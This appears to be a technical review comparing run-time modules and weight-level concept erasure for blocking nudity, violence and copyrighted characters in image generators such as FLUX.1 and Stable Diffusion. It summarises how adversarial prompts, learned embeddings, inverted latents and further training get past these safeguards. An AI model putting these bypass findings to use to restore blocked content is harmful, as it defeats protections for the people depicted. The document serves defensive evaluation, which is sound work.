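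In the released code (*UVR*; deng12yx, 2026), the early period ends at timestep 850. On FLUX.1-dev's standard schedule for a 1,024-pixel image, that covers about ten of the 28 steps, considerably more than the three in which text attention dominates. Anyone reproducing the results should therefore check which cut-off they are using.

### Results on nudity

Yang and colleagues used 854 sexual prompts from I2P and 1,039 adversarial prompts that combine an unsafe subject with style words known to evade filters. To test editing, they used FLUX.1-dev to generate unsafe images from both sets, then used those images as inputs. The table gives the number of outputs in which NudeNet detected nudity. EraseAnything fine-tunes the model, and DES alters the text embeddings.

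| Method | Text-to-image, I2P | Text-to-image, adversarial | Editing, I2P uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 207 | 449 | 175 |
| UVR | 40 | 97 | 46 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 46 | 220 | 69 |
| ESD | 48 | 193 | 94 |
| UCE | 53 | 239 | 102 |
| DES | 81 | 242 | 115 |
| EraseAnything | 86 | 265 | 97 |

On ordinary prompts, UVR's lead over Safe Latent Diffusion is only six pictures, which could be chance. UVR has a clear advantage on adversarial prompts, where it leaves half as many unsafe pictures as ESD, the next best method.

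The difference is even larger for uploaded images generated from adversarial prompts. UVR cuts the number of unsafe edits from 402 to 151, while EraseAnything leaves 400 and Safe Latent Diffusion more than 300. Methods that change how the model responds to text do little when the nudity comes from a picture. But 151 unsafe edits is still a lot for a service that has to block sexual images of real people.

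The paper's text and table use different baselines for editing. The table lists 175 and 402 unsafe edits without UVR, but the improvement in the text is calculated from 207 and 449. Those are the text-to-image counts, so they are probably the numbers of unsafe images uploaded for editing. If so, the editor made 32 and 47 of them safe even without UVR. The table's figures give reductions of 74% and 62%, neither of which matches the 77% erase rate for editing in the abstract. The text also gives the difference between 207 and 46 as 131 instead of 161.

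The abstract's 91% for text-to-image generation matches the share of adversarial prompts that produced no detected nudity. The unprotected model already scores 57% on that measure, and UVR reduced the number of unsafe pictures by 78%.

UVR also reduced unsafe outputs on two other sets of adversarial prompts, Prompt4Debugging and Ring-A-Bell. They fell from 80 to 16 of 107 in one set and from 96 to 24 of 272 in the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which result belongs to which set. On FLUX.1-schnell, a faster model distilled from FLUX.1-dev, the same anchors reduced the harmful rate from 42.9% to 14.7%, so an operator may be able to reuse anchors within a model family.

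UVR changed ordinary pictures little on average. Over 1,000 harmless captions, the VQA score was 87.44 with UVR and 87.48 without it, and the CLIP scores differed by 0.01. Yang and colleagues tested harmless edits on 100 picture-instruction pairs, too few to reveal occasional damage.

### Direct evidence on noise

Yang and colleagues removed parts of UVR one at a time, which tests noise directly. The published results on IRECE include no such test. The table shows the percentage of text-to-image outputs that still contained the target. The nudity column uses the adversarial prompts, and the other columns use 99 prompts each.

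| Version | Nudity | Pikachu | Blood | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 43.2 | 100 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| UVR without noise | 39.4 | 100 | 46.2 | 63.1 |
| UVR without joining patches | 19.9 | 39.2 | 45.5 | 54.8 |
| Full UVR | 9.3 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| UVR at all steps | 0.8 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 35.5 |

For nudity and Pikachu, the noise provides almost all the protection. Without it, every Pikachu prompt still produced a Pikachu. Joining the patches also helps, which supports the idea that a model can rebuild an object from gaps in a mask.

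UVR's noise works on a model with no erasure in its weights. Unlike IRECE, which replaces the region only once, UVR repeats the noise until the text has lost most of its influence. The patches then take their content mainly from their surroundings. This suggests repeating the disturbance in other modules too, at least while the prompt is still shaping the layout.

Adding noise at every step cuts nudity to 0.8%, but Yang and colleagues add it only in the early steps to avoid artefacts. The CLIP scores hardly reflect these artefacts. For nudity, the score is 31.32 with early noise and 31.30 with noise at every step, and only weapons show a clear fall, from 30.92 to 30.02. The scores apparently come from harmless captions, because the unprotected model has the same score for every target, so they are weak evidence about the pictures that received the most noise. A service that would otherwise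 block the output could reasonably accept some artefacts to get the lower rate.

The results for Pikachu, blood and weapons are less certain. Yang and colleagues counted a picture as harmful when its CLIP similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of Pikachu" passed a threshold they chose heuristically. With 99 prompts, sampling error alone is up to about ten percentage points either way.

In editing, weakening attention matters more than noise. When Yang and colleagues left attention at full strength, edits of unsafe uploads matched their instructions less closely than the unprotected model's edits did. For Pikachu, the CLIP score between output and instruction was 26.37 for the full method, 24.89 for the unprotected model and 20.55 without the weakened attention. The ranking was the same for the other three targets. The importance of attention makes sense if the reference keeps supplying the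 content throughout generation. For blood, the full method cut the failure rate in editing from 65.9% to 1.1%.

There is no editing test with only the noise removed. The published settings also list the noise strength under text-to-image generation and the attention factors under editing, so each task may rely mainly on one of the two operations. The strong result for noise therefore applies to written prompts and shouldn't be assumed to hold for uploaded images.

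### Setting the threshold

Image quality stays stable for values of τ between 0.3 and 0.65, but the harmful rate keeps falling as τ decreases. Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.6 for nudity, 0.5 for blood, 0.35 for Pikachu and 0.3 for weapons.

They select the threshold τ automatically by trying values from 0.9 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.05. They discard any value that lowers the CLIP score by 0.4 or more. From the rest, they take the highest value at which the harmful rate falls by more than six percentage points from the previous step. This rule stops at the first large improvement, even if a lower threshold would remove much more. An operator who considers missed content worse than damaged pictures should continue down the range and check harmless pictures at each value.

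### Running time and limits

On three RTX 4090 graphics cards, FLUX.1-dev takes 19 seconds to generate a 1,024-pixel image in 28 steps. With UVR it takes 25 seconds if the image is unsafe and 21 if it is safe, compared with 31 for Safe Latent Diffusion. For a service with mostly harmless traffic, UVR therefore increases running time by about 11%. It also uses about 3 megabytes of extra memory.

Yang and colleagues recommend UVR for content that is unacceptable in any context. A nude figure in a medical textbook has the same patches as one in pornography, so medical, artistic, educational and journalistic pictures need a separate check or a human reviewer. They warn that Grounded-SAM may outline abstract concepts poorly, although an operator could label two pictures by hand instead.

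The choice of uploads is a more serious gap, because FLUX.1-dev generated both the unsafe reference images and the pictures used for the anchors. The target may therefore look more similar across these two sets than it would between the anchor pictures and users' photographs. Yang and colleagues also report no attack designed to keep the patch scores below τ, and no results for learned embeddings. UVR examines the picture, so it could in principle catch an embedding's output, but an operator would have to test this.

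### Other attention-based defences for transformers

Users who can load their own adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, can bring back content that a model's developer suppressed. Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this case on FLUX.1-dev with an adapter trained for explicit pictures. They first train a sparse logistic regression on attention maps from labelled examples, which gives weights W for patterns that accompany unsafe content. At each denoising step, the module searches for new attention maps φ that minimise

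‖φ − Φ_safe‖² + λ·⟨φ, W⟩ + (1/η)·KL(φ‖Φ)

Φ is the model's current attention, and Φ_safe is a safe reference from the base model. The first term keeps Φ close to Φ_safe, the second penalises unsafe patterns, and the third discourages large changes. After five small updates, the network runs again with the new attention maps, so each step needs at least two passes.

The protection was limited. The share of pictures with nudity fell from 56.3% to 39.6% on I2P prompts, and only from 81.5% to 70.5% on the adversarial SneakyPrompts. ESD did worse, with 59.4% on I2P. When a vision-language model classified the I2P pictures, the share rated unsafe was much lower and fell from 8.1% to 1.7%, so the choice of detector affects the result more than the defence does. Azam and colleagues acknowledge that the learned patterns may miss some unsafe content and that attackers could learn to avoid them. Operators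 who need reliable blocking would do better to refuse untrusted adapters than to depend on this module.

Editing the text's value vectors also works less well on transformers. Zhou and colleagues adapted this approach to several models and counted nudity detections on I2P prompts. Detections fell from 406 to 26 (6% of the original number) in Stable Diffusion v1.4, from 351 to 60 (17%) in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 460 to 146 (32%) in FLUX.1. In FLUX.1 they edit only the double-stream blocks, because the single-stream blocks mix text and image too closely. The edit doesn't change image values, so it cannot directly block a reference picture.

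*SafeRoPE* (2026) finds that unsafe meaning is concentrated in a limited set of attention heads and rotates their vectors to suppress it. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) uses a single steering vector for celebrities, styles and nudity in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. *UniNDM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) detects sexual content from the noise that the model predicts in the early steps, with almost no extra computation. Such a detector could trigger a slower local defence only when it is needed.

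### Models that draw from coarse to fine

Next-scale autoregressive models generate images from coarse to fine instead of denoising them. Infinity, for example, first predicts one token for the whole image, then a 2 by 2 grid of tokens, then finer grids, each based on the coarser ones. It has cross-attention, so a module can still map where a concept appears, but a mask can't separate the target from its background at the first step, when there is only one token.

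Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleErasure*, therefore skip the first two grids and intervene from the third to the eighth. They compare each place's match with the unsafe concept against its match with unrelated concepts such as "sky" and "beach":

S = e^(s_unsafe) / (e^(s_unsafe) + Σ e^(s_unrelated))

The mask covers regions with a high S. This gives background regions a better match than the unsafe word, which should reduce the leakage that affects single-word maps. Inside the mask, the module steers the model's predictions away from the unsafe concept and towards a safe one.

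On 931 sexual prompts, detections of exposed body parts fell from 1,042 to 182, compared with 296 for an adapted ESD-x. The time per picture rose from 2.33 to 2.54 seconds. Removing the mask reduced the share of unsafe pictures further, from 10.0% to 3.7%, but made quality much worse, raising the FID on ordinary captions from 2.9 to 73.1.

Other researchers locate the concept in earlier grids. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SACE*, argue that the first grid determines the concept, and that attention maps from later grids are misleading because they inherit the earlier layout. They retrain the model on the first grid only. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, found 94.7% of the signal for their targets in the first two grids. Their run-time method replaces the prompt with a neutral one at the layers, grids and places where attention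 to the target is strongest. In Infinity-8B, it cut nudity detections from 211 to 55, but FID worsened from 29.3 to 52.4. Fine-tuning the same locations left 75 detections, with an FID of 29.9.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The first grids may well carry most of the concept, but they also carry the composition, so changing them at run time risks damaging the whole picture. The results for *ScaleErasure* show that intervening later still works, which counts against the stronger claim in *SACE* that later intervention is redundant. The third grid is therefore a better place to start for a run-time module that has to preserve the rest of the picture.

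## Choosing between a run-time module and erasure in the weights

The choice depends first on who controls the code that runs the model. A hosted service can pass every request through a module that users cannot skip, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Lu and colleagues say this weakness is why researchers turned from steering generation to changing the weights.

Erasure in the weights is harder for a user to remove than a run-time module, but further training can weaken it. Some methods also leave much of the model's ability to draw the concept intact.

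### When the original parts are public

Erasing a concept from a model's weights does not constrain users who can get the original weights elsewhere, as anyone can for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Erasure before release therefore limits users only if the developer has never published the unerased model.

The same applies to single components. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) presents HiRM, which changes only the first block of the CLIP text encoder. It trains that block to move the encoder's final output for the target's name towards a random vector, or towards a broader category such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Lee and colleagues moved the edited encoder to FLUX.1-dev without further training, and the success rate of one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 88.4% to 37.9%.

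HiRM's encoder is easy to swap in, but it is also easy to replace with the original, which is public. Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for "provider- or platform-controlled deployments". HiRM is closer to a run-time module than to other weight-level methods in terms of who can remove it.

### Ordinary training can undo erasure

People who download an image model often train it further, for example on a few photographs of a pet. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects erasure. They used several methods to erase the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion, then trained each resulting model further on four pictures of a dog.

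After customisation with DreamBooth, a common method that retrains the model on a new subject, ESD's failure rate rose from 2% to 24% on the simplest test and from 20% to 51% under one adversarial prompt attack. UCE's rates on the same two tests rose less, from 8% to 10% and from 36% to 48%. Under a second attack, however, ESD's failure rate fell from 47% to 24%.

SHACE, Li and colleagues' method, leaves 30 attention heads unchanged during erasure. They choose the heads whose output changes least when someone customises the original model, because later training tends to pull these heads back towards their original behaviour. After DreamBooth, SHACE's failure rate on the simplest test was 6%, compared with 34% when the same erasure could change every head. Protecting 30 random heads did just as well on that test, with a failure rate of 4%. The chosen heads did clearly better than random ones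 under only one of the two attacks, with a failure rate of 16% compared with 42%.

Deliberate retraining is harder to defend against. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other weight-level methods offer a general guarantee against a user who trains the model on pictures of the erased concept. They describe safety as "a lifecycle property rather than a one-time parameter modification". Contrary to the claim by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, erasure is not permanent even for some users who have no interest in the erased concept.

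### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure can work. With avoidance, the concept's name no longer guides the picture towards the concept, but the network can still draw it if guided there another way. With destruction, the name may still guide the picture towards the concept, but the network now assigns such pictures a low probability and produces something similar instead.

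Lu and colleagues expected destruction to give more consistent replacements, because guidance still steers toward the same place. To test this, they generated 25 pictures per concept at increasing strengths of erasure and tracked how the pictures changed. Gradient ascent often converged on a single substitute, as did Task Vector, which trains a model to draw the concept better and then moves the weights the opposite way. ESD's replacements varied more. They point out that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

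The recovery tests show the differences between the methods more clearly. In the table, "completed pictures" are those for which the unerased model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. RECE repeats UCE's edit on word vectors that still bring the concept back. Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, averaged over ten objects and three styles.

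| Method | Target, learned embedding | Target, completed pictures | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| UCE | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

The methods that resist recovery best also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO doesn't fit neatly into either the avoidance or the destruction group. It resists learned embeddings, but its rate for completed pictures rises from 3.2% when it takes over after five steps to 21.2% when it does so after ten. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the two as tendencies, and some methods show both.

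The middle column shows how well the weights alone can stop a concept that is already forming. This is useful for judging IRECE, which also intervenes after ten steps. UCE barely improves on the unerased model's rate of 78%, while gradient ascent almost always stops the concept.

Noise added during denoising can bring a concept back in some erased models. This is a risk for IRECE because the erased model has to redraw the cleared region, and a model that only avoids the concept may draw it again. Two of the three models in IRECE's published tests, those erased with ESD and UCE, tend to avoid the concept rather than lose the ability to draw it. A model that has largely lost that ability should be safer to use with IRECE, but this combination still needs testing.

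### What audits find inside erased models

An auditor who has the weights can examine a model's internal features as well as its images. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the original model's internal features with those of erased models. They identified features whose response to the target concept had weakened, then tested whether supplying the original response would restore the concept without changing the prompts or the erased weights.

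Researchers tested six erasure methods on each of 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Erasure had worked well enough to audit in 67 of the 78 combinations, and the concept returned in 40 of those. It returned in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted content. Results varied widely between characters. Pikachu came back in at most 25% of pictures with any method, while a Stormtrooper came back in 78% with ESD-x.

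The total of 40 is generous because it takes the better result from two versions of the audit on the same test scenes. Alone, the versions restored the concept in 22 and 37 combinations. In a fresh test on cats erased with UCE, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, and in none of 48 with random features. This difference was smaller than the margin the researchers had required in the main audit.

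The audit is also hard to interpret, because the restored signal comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The audit shows that an erased network can still turn such a signal into a cat, but Shi and colleagues leave open how much the network has retained by itself. Restoring the signal would be pointless as an attack, because anyone able to do it already has the unerased model.

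In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) give the erased network a partly denoised latent that contains the target and measure how well the network reconstructs it. They conclude that networks erased with methods built to resist adversarial prompts still retain the concept, and that the problem grows with the number of concepts erased. After they removed ten objects from SDXL, the audit's confidence score (lower is better) was 0.85 for ESD, 0.69 for AdvUnlearn and 0.62 for STEREO. Their own AVCE, which edits self-attention as well as cross-attention, scored 0.18.

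These object results are weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the older methods barely suppressed the objects even with ordinary prompts. A classifier still recognised the targets in 69% of AdvUnlearn's pictures and 72% of STEREO's, compared with 87% for the original model. AVCE reduced this rate to 8%, which is more convincing than its audit score because AVCE trains on signals similar to those used in the audit. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one audit protocol and three prompt attacks.

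### The price of robust erasure

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski et al., 2026) compares robustness with picture quality for nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Its own method finds the range of activations that the target concept produces in a layer and lets training change the layer's response freely there. It penalises changes to the response in neighbouring ranges, which mathematically bounds how far those responses can move.

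The first four columns of the table give the percentage of cases in which nudity appeared. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack optimises prompts against the erased model.

| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Learned embedding | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased model | 74.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 14.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 15.8 | 29.3 |
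| STEREO | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 20.0 | 70.5 | 35.8 | 70.5 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 41.9 | 5.3 | 66.3 | 13.4 | 29.4 |
| RECE | 4.2 | 53.1 | 9.5 | 46.3 | 14.9 | 30.9 |
| BARRIER | 3.2 | 37.9 | 16.8 | 13.7 | 16.6 | 30.4 |

STEREO is the strongest method overall. BARRIER resists learned embeddings much better than the methods without adversarial training, but STEREO beats it on every attack and on FID. BARRIER's mathematical bound doesn't change this, because it covers only what the method preserves. Miksa and colleagues state that the bound doesn't guarantee that the target concept has been erased.

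The identical quality scores for ESD and UCE are probably a copying error, since another table in the same work lists an FID of 15.1 for ESD-u and 14.1 for UCE.

STEREO's loss of quality looks small here, but averages over ordinary captions can hide the kind of damage to particular concepts that Lu and colleagues measured. Robustness can depend on the model. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO 4% of the time in the table above, but 70% of the time when Deng and colleagues used STEREO to erase nudity from SDXL.

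On FLUX.1-dev, BARRIER reduced nudity detections from 605 to 171 and left the CLIP score almost unchanged, but FID worsened from 21.3 to 31.1. EraseAnything left 199 detections with an FID of 21.8, so BARRIER erased slightly more nudity but changed ordinary pictures much more.

HiRM seems to preserve unrelated concepts far better than gradient ascent or STEREO. On the objects and styles that Lu and colleagues used, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 81.1% of HiRM's pictures, compared with 52.2% for gradient ascent and 52.8% for STEREO. However, HiRM erased the target less thoroughly. When the unerased model carried out the first five steps, the target appeared in 9.4% of HiRM's completed pictures, compared with 1.1% for gradient ascent and 3.2% for STEREO.

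Part of HiRM's lead may come from differences in the test. Lee and colleagues measured HiRM themselves but copied the other methods' figures from Lu and colleagues, and HiRM's 81.1% is higher than the 78% that the unerased model scored on the same concepts. HiRM also leaves the U-Net intact. If its edit barely changes the encoder's output for an empty prompt, the edited model should generate much the same image from an inverted latent with no prompt as the original model would.

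PARSE, from *To Erase, or Not to Erase* by Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), appears to avoid the trade-off. It searches the model's vocabulary for words that steer denoising the way the target does, and removes their directions from the cross-attention values, except for the parts they share with words it has to keep. It then looks for learned embeddings that still bring the target back and removes their directions too, with the same exception.

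When PARSE was used to erase nudity, three attacks succeeded between 2.7% and 5.4% of the time. Its FID was 14.24, compared with 14.23 for the unerased model and 16.71 for STEREO, so a defence can resist text attacks without losing much average image quality. But all three attacks work through text, and PARSE edits only the values that come from text. The *VisualErase* experiments described earlier suggest that such an edit would do little against an inverted latent with an empty prompt.

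### Comparing the two approaches

| | Run-time module | Erasure in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts while the operator runs it, but a user with the weights can leave it out | Stays in the released file, but further training can weaken it |
| Cost in advance | From almost nothing to training two extra models | From under a minute for UCE to many GPU-hours |
| Cost per image | From about 1% extra for IRECE to three times the usual total for Concept Corrector | Usually none |
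| Number of concepts | Each concept may need its own pass or mask | No extra time per image, but damage can grow with the list |
| Unnamed or abstract concepts | Some modules can work from a few labelled pictures | Most methods start from a name or a set of prompts |
| Reversibility | The operator can adjust it or switch it off for each request | The operator has to restore saved weights |
| Damage to other content | Mainly in pictures where the detector responds, including false alarms | Possible in any picture, especially of related concepts |

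On a busy service, training can soon take less GPU time than repeated work on every image. PARSE needs a one-off search that took 4.9 hours on eight H100 graphics cards, then 10.7 minutes on one card for each target, which makes about 39 GPU-hours for the first target. Safe Latent Diffusion added 1.14 seconds per image in the timings by Meng and colleagues. If we ignore the difference between graphics cards, PARSE uses less GPU time than Safe Latent Diffusion after about 124,000 images for the first target, and about 560 for each one after that. IRECE adds so little time per image that PARSE would use less only after about five million images, so running time is a poor reason to reject IRECE.

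Memory matters more to a small developer. HiRM needed 1.6 gigabytes for training, while six methods that train the denoising network needed between 9.5 and 29.

Long lists of concepts are difficult for both approaches. When Deng and colleagues used UCE and RECE to remove ten objects from SDXL at once, the classifier recognised none of the targets, but only because the models had collapsed. FID rose from 11.9 to more than 35. UCE had worked for about 100 artists on an older model, so the kind of concept may matter as much as the number. HiRM also became less precise when Lee and colleagues averaged separate edits for six styles. Accuracy on other styles was 65.6%, compared with about 90% when they erased one style at a time.

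Abstract concepts pose a problem for weight-level methods, which often need a harmless substitute. "Van Gogh" can be replaced with "painting", but nudity has no obvious broader category, and it depends on posture and context as well as words. Lee and colleagues instead estimate a direction for nudity from pairs of prompts with and without it. A run-time module can sometimes avoid the need to put the concept into words. The Unified Visual Safety Regulator, for instance, needs only a few example pictures, as long as someone can outline the concept in them. Saha and colleagues warn that PARSE may handle multi-word or context-dependent concepts less well, which could matter for a character with a long name.

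A run-time module can be turned off, which is useful when the rules change. For example, a service might license a character for one customer, or allow nudity in a medical tool but nowhere else. With a module, the service can make these exceptions through a setting on the request, whereas with erased weights it has to keep and run a second model.

### Using both

Weng and colleagues designed IRECE to run on an erased model, so it already combines the two approaches. The combination should help most when the two parts fail on different inputs.

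HiRM gives some support for this idea, although its tests combine two edits to the weights. On FLUX.1-dev, Lee and colleagues found that adding HiRM to ESD reduced the success rate of one set of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 41.1% to 12.6%. Adding it to EraseAnything reduced the rate from 29.5% to 3.2%. The CLIP score hardly changed in either case.

Combining two defences doesn't always work better than using one. Adding HiRM to CA, which retrains the denoiser, raised the success rate of the MMA attack from 3.2% to 4.4%. In another test, Lee and colleagues combined HiRM's edit for nudity with SPEED, which had erased 50 celebrities. Accuracy on the celebrities that should have remained fell from 88.5% to 79.3%. An operator should test the combined system on both blocked and permitted content, because testing each defence separately could miss such a loss.

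### A hosted editing service that blocks one character

Suppose a hosted service lets users upload pictures for editing and has to block one film character. The simplest defence is to check the upload and the finished picture with a recogniser trained on that character. If refusing the request is acceptable, the service may not need anything else.

A run-time module is worthwhile if the operator wants the service to return the rest of the edit without the character. For a model that starts from an inverted latent, noise replacement is a reasonable first choice because it acts on the image rather than the text. With FLUX.1-Kontext, the module also has to limit access to the reference tokens.

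Erasure in the weights is then a second layer. It helps determine what fills the cleared region, so it should change the model's predictions for an empty prompt as well as for the character's name. *VisualErase* trains for this directly and is a better candidate than UCE or HiRM, though someone would need to test it with IRECE. The edit should also leave similar characters intact. If it damages them, the service can weaken the edit and rely more on the final check.

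The final check is still necessary because, with ESD and an empty prompt, IRECE left the target in about 35% of white-box pictures. If the check caught 90% of those, a made-up figure, the character would still have a 3.5% chance of getting through on one attempt and about a 16% chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts. The service should therefore limit retries and stop editing an upload after repeated detections.

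### A developer who releases open weights

A developer who plans to publish a model can't rely on a module, although including one may help users who want the protection. IRECE would be an awkward choice because its safer version takes attention maps from the unerased model, so the developer would also have to publish the weights that the erasure was meant to replace.

The protection has to be in the released network, and the developer has to keep the original private. Users can too easily replace an edited text encoder with the public original. A method that reduces the denoising network's ability to draw the target is a better choice, even if it does more damage to unrelated content. How much damage is acceptable depends on the target. Losing half of the unrelated objects would be hard to justify to erase one painter's style.

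Before release, the developer should test the exact model that users will receive, because STEREO's results on Stable Diffusion v1.4 didn't carry over to SDXL. The tests should include learned embeddings and inverted latents, and the developer should repeat them after customising the model on several harmless subjects. A separate test should measure how much deliberate retraining it takes to restore the concept. The release notes can then describe how well the erasure withstood these tests, without calling it permanent.

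Making recovery inconvenient may be enough for a painter's style or a commercial character. Other content could cause serious harm even if only a few users restored it. Because nothing guarantees that retraining won't bring such content back, developers have a strong reason to keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service.
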